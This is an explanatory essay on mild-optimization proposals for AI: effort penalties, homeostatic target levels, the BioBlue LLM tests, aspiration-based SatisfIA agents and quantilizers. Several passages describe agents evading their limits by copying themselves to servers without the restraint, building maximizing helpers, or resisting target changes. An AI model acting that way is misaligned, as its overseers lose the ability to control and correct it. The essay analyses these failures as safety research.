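The Arbital entry on LessWrong objects that an agent may need only a little effort to build a helper AI that optimizes hard. Linsefors's penalty partly answers this because she preferred physical time, which keeps running while the helper works, to a count of computing steps. But the penalty can also give the agent a reason to build the helper, for example if building it takes an hour and it then finishes the job in a minute, while working alone would take a day. Nothing that happens after T affects U(T), so the agent also has no reason to make the helper stop, unless the designers add the shutdown term and people can recognize every successor.

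A penalty on thinking is easier to get around. A commenter on Kinniment's post asked why the agent wouldn't build a copy of itself without the constraint, since the penalty covers only its own thinking. Designers could also penalize the agent for its helpers' thinking, but they would have to avoid penalizing it for all the thinking that humans do in future.

Other loopholes concern what counts as computation. According to *On Regularised Utility Functions* (2019), an AI might switch to hardware on which its activity no longer technically counts, or invent a reversible computer that uses almost no energy. Developing either would take a great deal of thought and energy, which the penalty would cover.

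Kinniment makes a similar argument about helpers. She doubts that anyone can specify the penalty well, but thinks that even a poor one may keep the agent from evading it by delegating. At the first step the agent hasn't delegated anything, so its thinking is still penalized and it takes the first plan that is good enough. If many acceptable plans don't use helpers, it will probably choose one of those.

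This protection weakens over time. Once the agent escapes the penalty, it maximizes without restraint from the next step on. Kinniment notes that if the chance of escape is constant at each step, the agent will eventually escape. At 1% per step, the chance that it has escaped is 63% after 100 steps and over 99% after 500. Partial escapes reduce the penalty on thinking and make further escapes more likely, so the agent could shift suddenly from mild to hard optimization. The argument for this protection also works best if the agent finds plans more or less at random. A capable agent would probably have a good idea of which kinds of plan score well, and Kinniment expects delegation to score extremely well.

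A commenter on Roland Pihlakas's *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025) described an AI whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. The AI is "lazy", meaning that every thought and action is slightly unpleasant for it, so it won't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty. But it can rent a server and copy its own code there without the part that makes it lazy. The copy then works tirelessly to raise the probability of success from 99.99% to 99.9999%, with almost no effort from the original. The commenter compared this to someone taking Adderall because they can't concentrate at a desk job.

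### Target levels and balance

Pihlakas's own proposal puts the limit on the quantities that the agent affects. Each objective has a target level, and both shortfall and excess reduce the agent's score. He suggests a simple formula:

Reward = −Σ wᵢ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²,

where wᵢ is the weight of objective i. The best possible reward is zero, when every quantity is exactly at its target.

The formula is concave, which roughly means that each extra unit of a quantity helps less than the one before. Past the target, an extra unit does harm. For objectives with no natural target, such as saving money, Pihlakas recommends a concave function that keeps rising but more and more slowly, such as a logarithm. Economists call this diminishing returns.

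His usual example is food and drink, since eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink. Suppose an agent has ten hours, and each hour yields either 1.2 units of food or 1 unit of water. Its targets are 6 units of food and 5 of water. The table gives the scores for four ways of dividing the time, with equal weights and the square root as the function with diminishing returns.

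| Hours on food and on water | Food and water | Linear sum | Squared distance from targets | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 12 and 0 | 12 | −61 | 3.46 |
| 7 and 3 | 8.4 and 3 | 11.4 | −9.8 | 4.63 |
| 5 and 5 | 6 and 5 | 11 | 0 | 4.69 |
| 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 | 10 | −61 | 3.16 |

An agent that maximizes the linear sum gets only food, because an hour spent on food always adds 1.2 and an hour spent on water always adds 1, however much of each the agent already has. With squared distances, the value of more food falls as the agent approaches its target, while the value of water stays high until the agent has some, so the agent divides its time between them. The square roots also lead to a nearly even split, although they set no upper limit on either quantity.

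Pihlakas argues that this makes an agent safer because it can't push one objective to an extreme without falling behind on the others. He calls actively avoiding "too much" a stricter principle than mild optimization. It is stricter about outcomes but doesn't limit effort, so an agent could put extreme effort into keeping a quantity at a modest level.

Targets don't always prevent extremes, because a squared loss can grow without limit. Pihlakas warns that an objective the agent cannot achieve may take up all the agent's attention, since it always remains furthest from its target. Suppose designers mistakenly set a target of 100 for a quantity that is at 10 and hard to raise. Going from 10 to 11 cuts the squared loss from 8,100 to 7,921, a reduction of 179. The agent would make this change even if it had to push another objective 13 units off its target, which adds only 169 to the loss. The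 designers therefore need to choose the right targets as well as the right objectives. An agent that always attends to whatever is furthest from its target may also waste time going back and forth between food and water. Pihlakas lets the agent judge how long an imbalance can last.

Pihlakas also expects homeostatic agents to accept interruptions and new targets, because their design assumes that targets may change. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because an agent that judges the future by its present targets will treat a planned change as a shortfall or an excess to prevent. He acknowledges that the details still need to be worked out and tested.

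### Spending without limit on certainty

According to Pihlakas, an agent that has reached all its targets is content to remain idle. That would be true if the agent knew for certain that it had reached them. If it is uncertain, and n is the number of paperclips in a bin that should hold 100, its expected loss is

E[(100 − n)²] = (100 − E[n])² + Var(n).

The last term is the variance of n, which measures how uncertain the number is. An agent that expects exactly 100 paperclips can still improve its score by reducing the variance with better locks, more guards and repeated counting.

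Squaring the shortfall gives rare disasters a large weight. A 1% risk that thieves will take all 100 paperclips adds 0.01 × 100² = 100 to the expected loss, as much as being ten paperclips short for certain. Cutting the risk to 0.01% leaves an expected loss of 1, and cutting it to 0.0001% leaves 0.01. Each cut gains less than the last, but the agent can always lower its expected loss by reducing the risk further. The capped satisficer and the agent that paints one car pink have the same problem.

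Pihlakas sees this danger in safety objectives. He writes that an AI with an excessively strong safety constraint might use all the resources in the universe to verify that it was safe, and he proposes diminishing returns for safety checks too. This works as long as the agent has better uses for its resources. But once its other objectives have reached their targets, even a tiny gain in certainty is worth pursuing unless the goal also penalizes time or effort. If the penalty for another guard were 1 unit of reward, the agent wouldn't hire one to cut the expected loss from 1 to 0.01.

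A helper that is easy to create also weakens the balance, because it makes the agent's time less scarce. The commenter who described the lazy AI asked why an agent with several objectives would have to choose between them, when it could eat lunch while its subagent builds the fortress. In the food and water example, the agent balances its objectives only because an hour spent on one is not available for the other.

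Pihlakas agreed that this could plausibly happen, and said homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient. He disputed that the helper would have no downside for the main agent, since the main agent would be accountable for the helper's actions. He said a properly built helper should also respect the main agent's other objectives and stop building walls when those needed attention. He added that a request for 100 paperclips doesn't usually mean the number must stay at 100, because someone will probably come to collect them.

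Accountability restrains the agent only if the agent's goal includes accountability or somebody can enforce it. But targets do have an advantage over laziness, which penalizes only the agent's own activity and not a helper's. Targets are about the state of the world, so a helper that makes too many paperclips, or damages something else on the list, lowers the main agent's score. The agent therefore has a reason to build helpers that share its targets. Those helpers would still seek certainty, though, and could damage anything the designers left off the list.

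### Tests on language models

In March 2025, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, tested whether language models can follow goals of this kind. Their benchmarks, called BioBlue, leave out maps and movement. At each step, the model reads a short text with the current levels and the reward for its last action, and then decides what to do next. It can see the history of earlier steps. The researchers tested two models, which they call Model A and Model B, on four tasks:

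| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a resource that regrows | Model A let the resource build up and then used too little. Model B used too much and slowed its regrowth, but never exhausted it. |
| Keep one level near its target despite random changes | Both models largely succeeded. |
| Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both models pushed one level far too high, and sometimes neglected a level. |
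| Harvest two goods with diminishing returns, under a limit on the total per step | Both models frequently maximized one good and ignored the other. |

In the third task, one model began to increase its consumption at every step. In the fourth, an explicit hint to balance the two goods improved the results considerably, though models still failed occasionally. Models often did well at first, and in some trials until the end, but once they went wrong they usually didn't recover. They failed at different points, but their actions afterward usually followed typical patterns.

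Pihlakas and colleagues conclude that the models appear able to handle several limited objectives but have an underlying bias towards maximizing a single one without limit. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), a preprint revised in February 2026, maintains this view. It says that the failures "systematically resemble runaway optimisers" and aren't just a loss of context or coherence.

The resemblance in behaviour doesn't show that the models were maximizing their reward. The rewards followed the concave curves, so a model that raised one level far above its target was lowering its reward and could see that it was. A competent maximizer of that reward would have stopped. The tests therefore show that two models from early 2025 didn't consistently follow a concave goal given in a text prompt, not that such a goal fails to restrain a maximizer. Newer models may not be affected in the same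 way.

### Why the models failed

A simpler explanation is that the models were continuing a pattern. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, and after many similar steps most of the text they see is a record of their own earlier moves. If a model has raised its consumption several times in a row, the obvious continuation is to raise it again. This would also explain why some models kept switching back and forth for no reason, and why they rarely recovered. Pihlakas and colleagues call this self-imitation drift and accept that it could partly explain the unlimited maximizing.

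They cite two studies that fit this explanation. Anil and colleagues' *Many-shot Jailbreaking* found that hundreds of examples of bad behaviour in a prompt can lead a model to behave badly. Long, repetitive contexts can therefore override a model's training. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench*, models ran a simulated vending machine business, and every model failed in some runs. These failures had no clear connection to when the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, filled up. BioBlue's failures also came long before the window was full. This timing is evidence against a simple lack of memory, but it is compatible with a repeated pattern taking hold, which can happen well before the window fills.

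The other explanations that Pihlakas and colleagues offer concern training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards, usually on the assumption that more reward-producing activity is better, and a confused model may fall back on that assumption. Developers may also combine several training objectives in a linear sum, which would teach the model that doing very well on one can make up for neglecting another. The researchers note that a 2022 Anthropic paper on training for helpfulness and harmlessness weighted the two linearly. They also suggest that long, repetitive tasks may shift a model's internal state in a way resembling human stress or boredom.

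Pattern continuation should be fairly easy to test. An experimenter could show a model that has gone wrong the same current levels without the history of its moves. If it returned to sensible behaviour, the history probably caused the failure, while continued overconsumption would suggest that the cause was something the model had learned in training. The success on the single-target task doesn't separate the two explanations, because a model that keeps one level steady also creates a good pattern to continue. In June 2025, Pihlakas's *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* collected ideas for preventing the failures and for investigating them without access to the models' internal workings.

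### Training agents on concave goals

A more direct test of homeostatic goals is to train agents on them. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduced benchmarks for this in simple grid worlds. The eight main environments test, for example, whether an agent maximizes something that should stay near a target, neglects a safety constraint or uses up a shared resource.

In December 2025, Pihlakas reported in *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* that standard reinforcement learning algorithms were not a good fit for these tasks by themselves. He was also trying imitation learning, in which an agent learns from examples of good behaviour, but this wasn't yet enough to solve the benchmarks. He cites a more positive result from a 2023 study of objectives without upper limits, in which some concave utility functions made training faster than certain alternatives did.

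Pihlakas's agenda is to demonstrate that concave goals improve alignment, build benchmarks that measure how well existing models can learn them, and change the training methods or find new ones where the models fall short. He also lists ways a well-trained agent could go wrong. An adversary might force it to respond by pushing one of its quantities far from the target, or exploit its willingness to cooperate. AIs without its limits might gain more power and come to dominate it.

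Pihlakas also considers goals that mix targets with open-ended objectives. The reward for open-ended objectives usually grows only logarithmically, while the penalty for missing a target grows much faster. He calls this growth exponential, though the squared formula makes it quadratic. Either way, the penalty for a large deviation from a target will usually outweigh any gain in money or resources, as he intends. But open-ended objectives can also bring losses, such as debt, and keeping the function concave there means that the penalty must grow faster as the debt increases. Pihlakas warns that if designers get this wrong, the penalty for losses could outweigh the targets and cause the runaway behaviour that the targets were meant to prevent.

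## Aspiration-based agents

An aspiration-based agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target. Unlike a satisficer, it treats an expected value above the target as a failure too. Much of the work on such agents comes from SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. In spring 2024, about a dozen people worked on it for a few hours a week.

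The project's April 2024 series begins with *Informal introduction*, which argues that it may be impossible to write down any function that an AI could safely maximize. People disagree about values, a function capturing them might be too complicated to compute, and it might be impossible to verify that the AI followed it. The team therefore assumes that an AI must not maximize any function of the state or history of the world. It also assumes that designers write the decision procedure by hand, so that training can't produce a maximizer, and that the agent already has a good model of the world.

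In the team's main example, a household eats 21 apples a week and wants to keep 5 spare. If it has x apples left, it asks its robot to buy 21 + (5 − x) on average. The household doesn't want as many apples as possible, so the number of apples is not a utility.

### Meeting the target step by step

The algorithm in *Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024) starts by working out what the agent could achieve. For each state s, it computes the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could still collect, V_min(s) and V_max(s). It does the same for each action a in that state, which gives Q_min(s, a) and Q_max(s, a). These calculations run backwards from the end of the task:

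Q_max(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [change in the quantity + V_max(s′)]

V_max(s) = the highest Q_max(s, a) of any action a

Replacing the maximum with the minimum in the same calculation gives the lowest totals. A target E is feasible if it lies between V_min and V_max at the start.

An agent can crudely meet any feasible target E for the average of a quantity by maximizing the quantity throughout with some probability p and minimizing it throughout otherwise. The right p makes the average equal E. But if the quantity is the global mean temperature and the target is its pre-industrial value, this agent might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

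The actual algorithm looks for intermediate actions. In a state s with target E(s), the agent goes through five steps:

1. It gives each action its own target E(s, a), which is the value between Q_min(s, a) and Q_max(s, a) that is closest to E(s).
2. It picks one action whose target is at or below E(s) and one whose target is at or above it. The two may be the same action.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average of their targets equal E(s).
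4. It carries out the chosen action and observes the next state s′.
5. It gives s′ a target at the same relative position in its range as the action's target had in the action's range.

In symbols, the last step is

λ = (E(s, a) − Q_min(s, a)) / (Q_max(s, a) − Q_min(s, a))

E(s′) = V_min(s′) + λ (V_max(s′) − V_min(s′)).

Suppose the robot should bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take public transport, or stay at home. Public transport arrives before closing time only two times in three. At the market, the robot buys one or two packs of three apples. The expected total is 3 to 6 apples if it walks, 2 to 4 if it takes public transport, and 0 if it stays at home.

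The target of 2.5 lies within the range for public transport, 2 to 4, so the robot can choose public transport with certainty. The target is a quarter of the way up that range. If the robot reaches the market, where the range is 3 to 6, its new target is also a quarter of the way up, at 3 + ¼ × 3 = 3.75. It meets this target by buying one pack with probability ¾ and two packs with probability ¼. The overall average is ⅔ × 3.75 = 2.5.

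The robot could also have picked walking and staying at home in step 2. The closest it can get to 2.5 by walking is 3, so it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys one pack. The table compares these methods with the crude one (the comparison is an addition to the original example):

| Method | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize or minimize throughout | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
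| Take public transport | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Walk or stay at home | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

### What the algorithm guarantees

*Formal framework, basic algorithm* proves that the expected total equals the target whichever actions the agent picks in step 2. Step 3 ensures that the two actions' targets average to the state's target. Step 5 preserves the average when the next state is uncertain, because an action's lowest and highest expected totals are both averages over the states that may follow. For example, if every next state gets a target a quarter of the way up its range, the average of those targets is a quarter of the way up the action's range.

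The proof assumes that the target is feasible at the start and that the agent's model predicts the next states with the correct probabilities. For example, if public transport actually arrived in time on only half of the trips, the robot that relied on it would average 1.875 apples instead of 2.5. The proof also assumes that the model has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one, though according to the post, the idea should also work without this restriction.

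The agent can still behave in extreme ways while meeting the guarantee. When a target lies outside an action's range, step 1 moves it to the nearest end of that range. If the agent then takes that action, it behaves like a maximizer or a minimizer for the rest of the task. This is harmless when it means buying one pack instead of two, but it might be harmful in a richer environment. Designers could compute the ranges from policies that are more moderate than the maximizing and minimizing ones, but this would also narrow the range of targets the agent can meet.

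Another option is to rescale the target in step 1 as well, so that it rarely reaches the end of a range, but this makes the results more variable. Suppose an agent can buy up to one apple a day for two days and wants one in total. With rescaling, it tosses a coin each day and ends up with no apples a quarter of the time and two apples a quarter of the time. The original step 1 would give it exactly one.

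### Using the remaining freedom for safety

Usually only one policy, or a few equivalent ones, will maximize a quantity, but many policies can give it a particular average. A target interval allows even more. Designers can use this freedom to steer the agent towards safer actions in step 2. To keep the average inside the interval, the agent gives each action an interval no wider than the state's own, so that the mixture in step 3 also fits.

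Choosing a good safety criterion is harder than it sounds. The SatisfIA team imagined an agent that must return with 14 apples after seven days and can harvest or eat up to six a day. They tried criteria that were supposed to discourage extreme actions:

| What the agent minimizes each day | Apples harvested per day |
|---|---|
| How far its target is from the middle of the action's range | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
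| The size of the day's harvest | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| A combination of the two | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more on a later day |

The first criterion makes the agent rush, the second makes it procrastinate, and combining them still makes it begin with the largest possible harvest. The team attributed this to the criteria looking only one step ahead. The same problem appears in the shopping example, where a rule that keeps each action's target as close as possible to 2.5 would favour public transport, although walking or staying at home gives less variable results.

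*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) proposes criteria with a longer horizon. One is the variance of the final total, and another is how far the agent's behaviour departs from a default policy, such as one learned by observing humans. A third, the disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of action sequences still open to the agent. With two steps left, it is log 100 (about 4.6) if each step has ten options and log 4 (about 1.4) if each has two.

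Avoiding a high disordering potential should discourage the agent from gaining the ability to cause many different outcomes, which is close to what Turner and Tadepalli mean by power. But an irreversible disaster can leave the world very predictable, so this criterion can't be the only one.

### Several quantities at once

Most tasks involve more than one quantity, so Dima and colleagues let the user specify a set of acceptable averages for these quantities. For example, an order for ten apples or oranges at no more than €1 each allows any combination of o oranges, a apples and cost c with o + a = 10 and c ≤ 10. The agent never adds the quantities up into a single score. The set must be convex, meaning that a mixture of two acceptable averages is also acceptable.

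With one quantity, the results the agent can achieve form a range between two numbers. With d quantities they form a complicated shape, so the algorithm uses a simpler shape inside it, whose corners are the expected results of d + 1 reference policies. With two quantities, the simpler shape is a triangle. Suppose three policies yield no apples for €0, ten apples for €10 and ten apples for €20. The triangle then includes five apples for €6, which the agent can achieve on average by following the three policies with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%.

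The agent chooses its actions step by step rather than committing to one of the reference policies at the start. At each step it picks one action freely and, for each corner of the shape, another that can pull the average towards that corner. For each action, it moves a copy of the target set to where that action can reach it, shrinking the copy if necessary. It then chooses among these actions at random, giving the freely picked one the highest probability that keeps the average within the original set. Safety criteria can influence which actions it picks.

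The guarantee also holds for several quantities, provided that the target set initially overlaps the shape. The quantities can also be probabilities of events, so a user could ask for at least a 90% chance of success and at most a 1% chance of some accident.

The preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, which may be enormous in a realistic model. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies. They ran simulations with d quantities, for d from one to eight, using 1,000 random environments for each value of d. The search took fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average.

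### Learning to meet an aspiration

The planning algorithm needs a model of the world, while the project's earlier work tried to do without one. During a 2023 internship with Heitzig, Clément Dumas modified Q-learning, a method that estimates the total reward Q(s, a) following each action. After every step, ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state.

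Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, first replaced the maximum with a point a fraction λ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest. The agent maximizes at λ = 1 and minimizes at λ = 0. But designers can't tell from λ alone how much reward the agent will collect. In one of Dumas's examples the expected total is 20λ², so λ = 0.5 yields 5 out of a possible 20. Such a gap arises, for instance, when the reward depends on two good choices in a row.

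He therefore gave the agent a target for its total reward. The simplest way to update the target is to subtract each reward as it arrives, which Dumas calls a hard update. In his counterexample, the target is 10 and the first action yields 15 or 1 with equal chances. If the agent gets 15, it has overshot and can't go back, but if it gets 1, it collects another 9 to reach the target. Its total therefore averages 12.5. To average 10, it would have to settle for a total of 5 after getting 1.

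Dumas's alternative, aspiration rescaling, works like step 5 of the planning algorithm and corrects for both kinds of luck. To use it, the agent must also learn the lowest and highest values.

*Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (Dumas and Heitzig, 2023) reports tests of these methods with neural networks in three environments: a repeated choice between slot machines, a boat race on a small grid, and an empty room where the agent is rewarded only for reaching the exit. The results were promising with the slot machines but fell short in the more complex environments.

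Aspiration rescaling was less stable than the hard update, despite its better theoretical properties. Early in training, the agent's estimates were too low, so it took the best actions and overshot its target. Later it learned to compensate by avoiding rewards near the end of each round. As it stopped exploring, it could get stuck with a policy that still missed the target on average.

Ordinary Q-learning only needs to rank actions correctly. Suppose two actions are worth 4 and 8, but the agent estimates them at 1 and 2. A maximizer still picks the better one. An agent with a target of 6 should alternate between them to average 6, but its estimates put 6 out of reach, so it always picks the better action and gets 8.

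A later version learned the upper and lower bounds separately. After 100,000 training steps, the policies for both bounds had settled in the slot machine and boat environments, but their estimates were still too low. Rescaling matched the hard update only after a million steps. This version also did poorly in the empty room, possibly because one bounding policy stayed in a corner while the other headed for the exit, so the two learned about different parts of the room. The post doesn't test this explanation.

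These failures show that the guarantee is hard to keep when an agent has to learn the necessary values. They don't count against aspirations as a goal, because they came from inaccurate estimates. Heitzig switched to planning partly because of the difficulty with learned values, and *Informal introduction* reports that planning worked much better.

*Sat-EnQ* (Çiftçi, 2025) uses satisficing in Q-learning as a stage in training a better maximizer, whereas SatisfIA is meant to avoid the maximizer. A group of small networks first learns under a limit on how quickly its value estimates can grow, which prevents severe overestimates. A larger network then learns from the group and continues with ordinary maximizing training.

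### Who sets the target, and does it permit gambles?

SatisfIA's agents get their targets from users, so their mildness depends on what users ask for. In the shopping example, a target of 2.5 leaves the robot several options, but a target of 5.7 requires it to buy two packs at least 90% of the time. If a user always asks for nearly as much as possible, the agent is close to a maximizer.

A commenter on Heitzig's research agenda argued that any highly competent agent whose goals differ from ours is dangerous, whether or not it optimizes. In the commenter's view, a world that is 10% paperclips and 90% other things we don't care about is no better than one that is all paperclips. Heitzig replied that people might survive in the first world. He considers giving up optimization necessary for safety but not sufficient. He also thinks mismatched goals are unavoidable, since people's goals conflict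 with one another and no AI can match them all.

The target also applies only to an average, and a gamble between two disasters can still meet it on average. This hardly matters for weekly apple shopping, where surpluses and shortages even out, but it matters for fixing the climate, which nobody can attempt many times. To address this, *Formal framework, basic algorithm* suggests limiting the standard deviation and requiring at least a 95% chance that 8 billion people survive. Such limits help if designers think of the right ones, which is the same difficulty as in writing a utility function. A limit can still be easier to get right, because it only has to exclude the worst outcomes.

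A commenter on *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* worried that the approach was "kicking the can down the road", since a powerful agent might try unreasonably hard to maximize its chance of getting exactly the right number of apples. The reply was that the agent aims only for the right average over many trials, not to maximize that chance. Heitzig has also said that users should ask for a probability of success well below 100%. If the target is a 90–95% chance that a car is pink, the agent has no reason to guard the car to raise that chance to 99.99%, and doing so would violate its goal.

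### Whether maximization comes back

Another commenter doubted that a non-optimizing agent was a coherent idea, because an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it maximized some utility function. Heitzig answered that this is trivially true of any program, since one can always define a function that is 1 for whatever the program does and 0 for everything else. *Informal introduction* therefore calls an agent a maximizer only if it actually searches for the action with the highest value and takes it.

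Strict safety criteria could bring maximization back, since an agent that always picks the action with the lowest safety penalty would exploit any flaw in the penalty. Dima and colleagues recommend choosing actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−β × penalty). If two actions have penalties of 0 and 1, the agent is about 3 times as likely to choose the safer one when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 10. A high β amounts to strict minimization, while a low β lets the agent often ignore the criteria. The paper gives no general rule for setting β.

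The algorithm also maximizes internally, because it has to work out how a maximizer would behave to know what is feasible. The agent doesn't normally carry out the maximizer's plan, but a system that has computed it may be easier to turn into a maximizer. More moderate reference policies would reduce this risk if designers could find them without a similar search.

The remaining worry is that the agent might build a maximizer to help it. As with Pihlakas's target levels, an upper limit restrains such a helper only in the quantities that the target covers. Even for those quantities, the agent could meet a target of 2.5 expected apples by taking a 2.5-in-a-million chance of starting a machine that makes a million apples, and otherwise doing nothing. A limit on the variance in the number of apples would rule this out.

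The team's *Outlook* (2024) sketches a partial remedy in which agents divide a task into subtasks at several levels, and each subtask could have its own aspiration. Helpers would then be mild too, as long as the agent delegated only in this way, but the basic algorithm doesn't require it to.

The guarantee also doesn't cover self-modification. The designers fix the decision procedure, and the model treats the agent as separate from its environment, so the agent doesn't consider rewriting its own code as an action. *Informal introduction* acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might cause others to maximize on its behalf. It suggests an extra rule, "do not cause maximization by other agents", but leaves that outside the project's scope for now.

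## Quantilizers and what they guarantee

An aspiration-based agent can usually meet its target in many ways, so designers have to invent safety criteria to steer it towards a harmless one. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer relies instead on a distribution of actions that people already regard as acceptably safe. Taylor described it in a September 2015 post, the earliest listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, and then in a 2016 workshop paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization".

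### How a quantilizer chooses

The reference distribution D gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person doing the same job would take it. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected proxy utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of D. This fraction is measured by probability, not by the number of actions, so common actions are still more likely to be picked from it than rare ones.

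Suppose a courier firm wants an AI to choose routes, and the proxy is the number of minutes saved. The firm's human couriers supply D, and q is 0.25:

| Route | Minutes saved | Chance that a human takes it | Chance that the quantilizer takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut through red lights | 10 | 5% | 20% |
| Motorway | 8 | 10% | 40% |
| Main road | 5 | 25% | 40% |
| Side streets | 1 | 60% | 0% |

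The best quarter of D contains the short cut (5%), the motorway (10%) and part of the main road (10 of its 25 percentage points). Dividing these shares by 0.25 gives the last column. The quantilizer saves 7.2 minutes on average, while the humans save 3.15. A maximizer would run the red lights every time and save 10 minutes.

If P(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks action a, then

P(a) = D(a)/q for actions entirely inside the best fraction q,

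P(a) = 0 for actions entirely outside it,

and the action at the cutoff gets whatever probability is left. If several actions tie there, Turner and Tadepalli divide the remainder in proportion to their probabilities under D.

A quantilizer with q = 1 samples from the reference distribution D. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions with nonzero probability under D.

The agent doesn't need a complete list of actions. To approximate a 0.01-quantilizer, it can

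1. draw 10,000 actions from the reference distribution,
2. estimate the expected proxy utility of each,
3. keep the 100 with the highest estimates, and
4. pick one of those 100 at random.

This becomes expensive when q is tiny, because the agent needs about 1/q draws to find even one action in the best fraction q.

MIRI called quantilization a formalization of satisficing when it announced the paper. But a satisficer's threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan it picks, whereas a quantilizer's rule gives every plan a definite probability. If people would almost never choose a plan like Armstrong's cream cheese plan, the quantilizer will almost never choose it either, unless q is small enough to offset that rarity.

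### The bound on hidden costs

The proxy leaves some harms out. In MIRI's example, an AI told to make money on the stock market ignores whether it causes a crash. Let c(a) be the nonnegative hidden cost of action a. The designers don't know which actions are costly.

The quantilizer's probability for any action is at most D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

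Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of acting according to the reference distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the reference distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. This holds for every cost function that is never negative. In the courier example, if running red lights is the only harmful action, the quantilizer does it four times as often as the humans, which is exactly 1/q. If driving through side streets were the only harmful action, the quantilizer would cause no harm.

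Consider a million actions that are all equally likely under D. One is disastrous, and it also has the highest proxy score. A maximizer picks it for certain. A 0.01-quantilizer picks at random from the best 10,000 actions, so the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The table adds other values of q and assumes that the proxy scores are evenly spaced between 0 and 1:

| Way of choosing | Chance of disaster | Average proxy score |
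|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution (q = 1) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1 in 100,000 | 0.95 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 1 in 10,000 | 0.995 |
| 0.001-quantilizer | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9995 |
| Maximizer | Certain | 1 |

Each step down the quantilizer rows multiplies the risk by ten and adds less to the score than the step before. Going from the 0.01-quantilizer to the maximizer improves the score by only 0.005. The quantilizer does well here because good scores are common. If 999,990 of the actions scored 0 and only ten scored 1, a 0.01-quantilizer would average 0.001.

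### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that quantilization is the best rule of its kind. Suppose designers know only that hidden costs are never negative and that their average under the reference distribution is at most k. They want to limit the worst-case expected cost to k/q. The optimality theorem says that no way of choosing that respects this limit has a higher expected proxy utility than the q-quantilizer. For any other rule S, writing E_S for the average over the actions that S chooses,

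if E_S[c] ≤ k/q for every cost c ≥ 0 with E_D[c] ≤ k, then E_S[U] ≤ E_P[U].

In the proof, a single action a has cost k/D(a) and every other action has cost zero, so the average cost under D is exactly k. Under S, the average cost is k × S(a)/D(a), which stays within k/q only if S(a) is at most D(a)/q. Since a could be any action, this cap applies to every action. The quantilizer gets the most proxy utility under these caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

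The same argument explains why a quantilizer has to randomize. An agent that always took the action at the 99th percentile would look just as moderate, but if that action were the disastrous one, the agent would be certain to cause the disaster. Maximizing the proxy score plus a bonus for actions that are common under D doesn't help either. In the million-action example, every action is equally common, so the bonus doesn't change their ranking and the agent still picks the disastrous one.

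A LessWrong user asked in 2023 why quantilizers don't also cut off the top of the distribution. An agent that sampled between the 98th and 99th percentiles, for instance, would have the same worst-case limit as a 0.01-quantilizer, because it also concentrates on 1% of D, but it would get a lower proxy score. If designers know nothing about where in the distribution the costs are, cutting off the top only loses utility.

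However, the usual argument for mild optimization assumes that designers know something about where hidden harm lies. According to extremal Goodhart, a proxy is most likely to fail at its highest values. If the hidden harm is concentrated in the top 0.01% of actions, a quantilizer that skips those actions avoids nearly all of it and loses little by doing so. The theorem doesn't count against this design, because it applies only when designers lack this information.

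### Carey's robust reward problem

Taylor's theorem assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only make an action worse. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, dropped this assumption and compared quantilizing with maximizing and with imitation. His post on the same work, *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019), defines a "robust reward problem" by five components:

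- A, the set of actions. For a task with many steps, these are whole policies.
- U, the explicit reward, which is the proxy utility.
- I, the implicit rewards that the designers consider possible. An implicit reward is the difference between what they want and what U measures, and it can be positive or negative.
- D, the distribution of actions in human demonstrations.
- k, the largest average implicit loss in those demonstrations.

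The agent's true performance is the explicit reward plus the implicit reward. The goal is to find the strategy with the best guaranteed average performance, whichever of the possible implicit rewards is the real one. Without the limit k, no strategy could guarantee anything. Carey justifies the limit by comparing the designer to a teacher, who may forget to mention some mistakes but shouldn't often make them while demonstrating the task.

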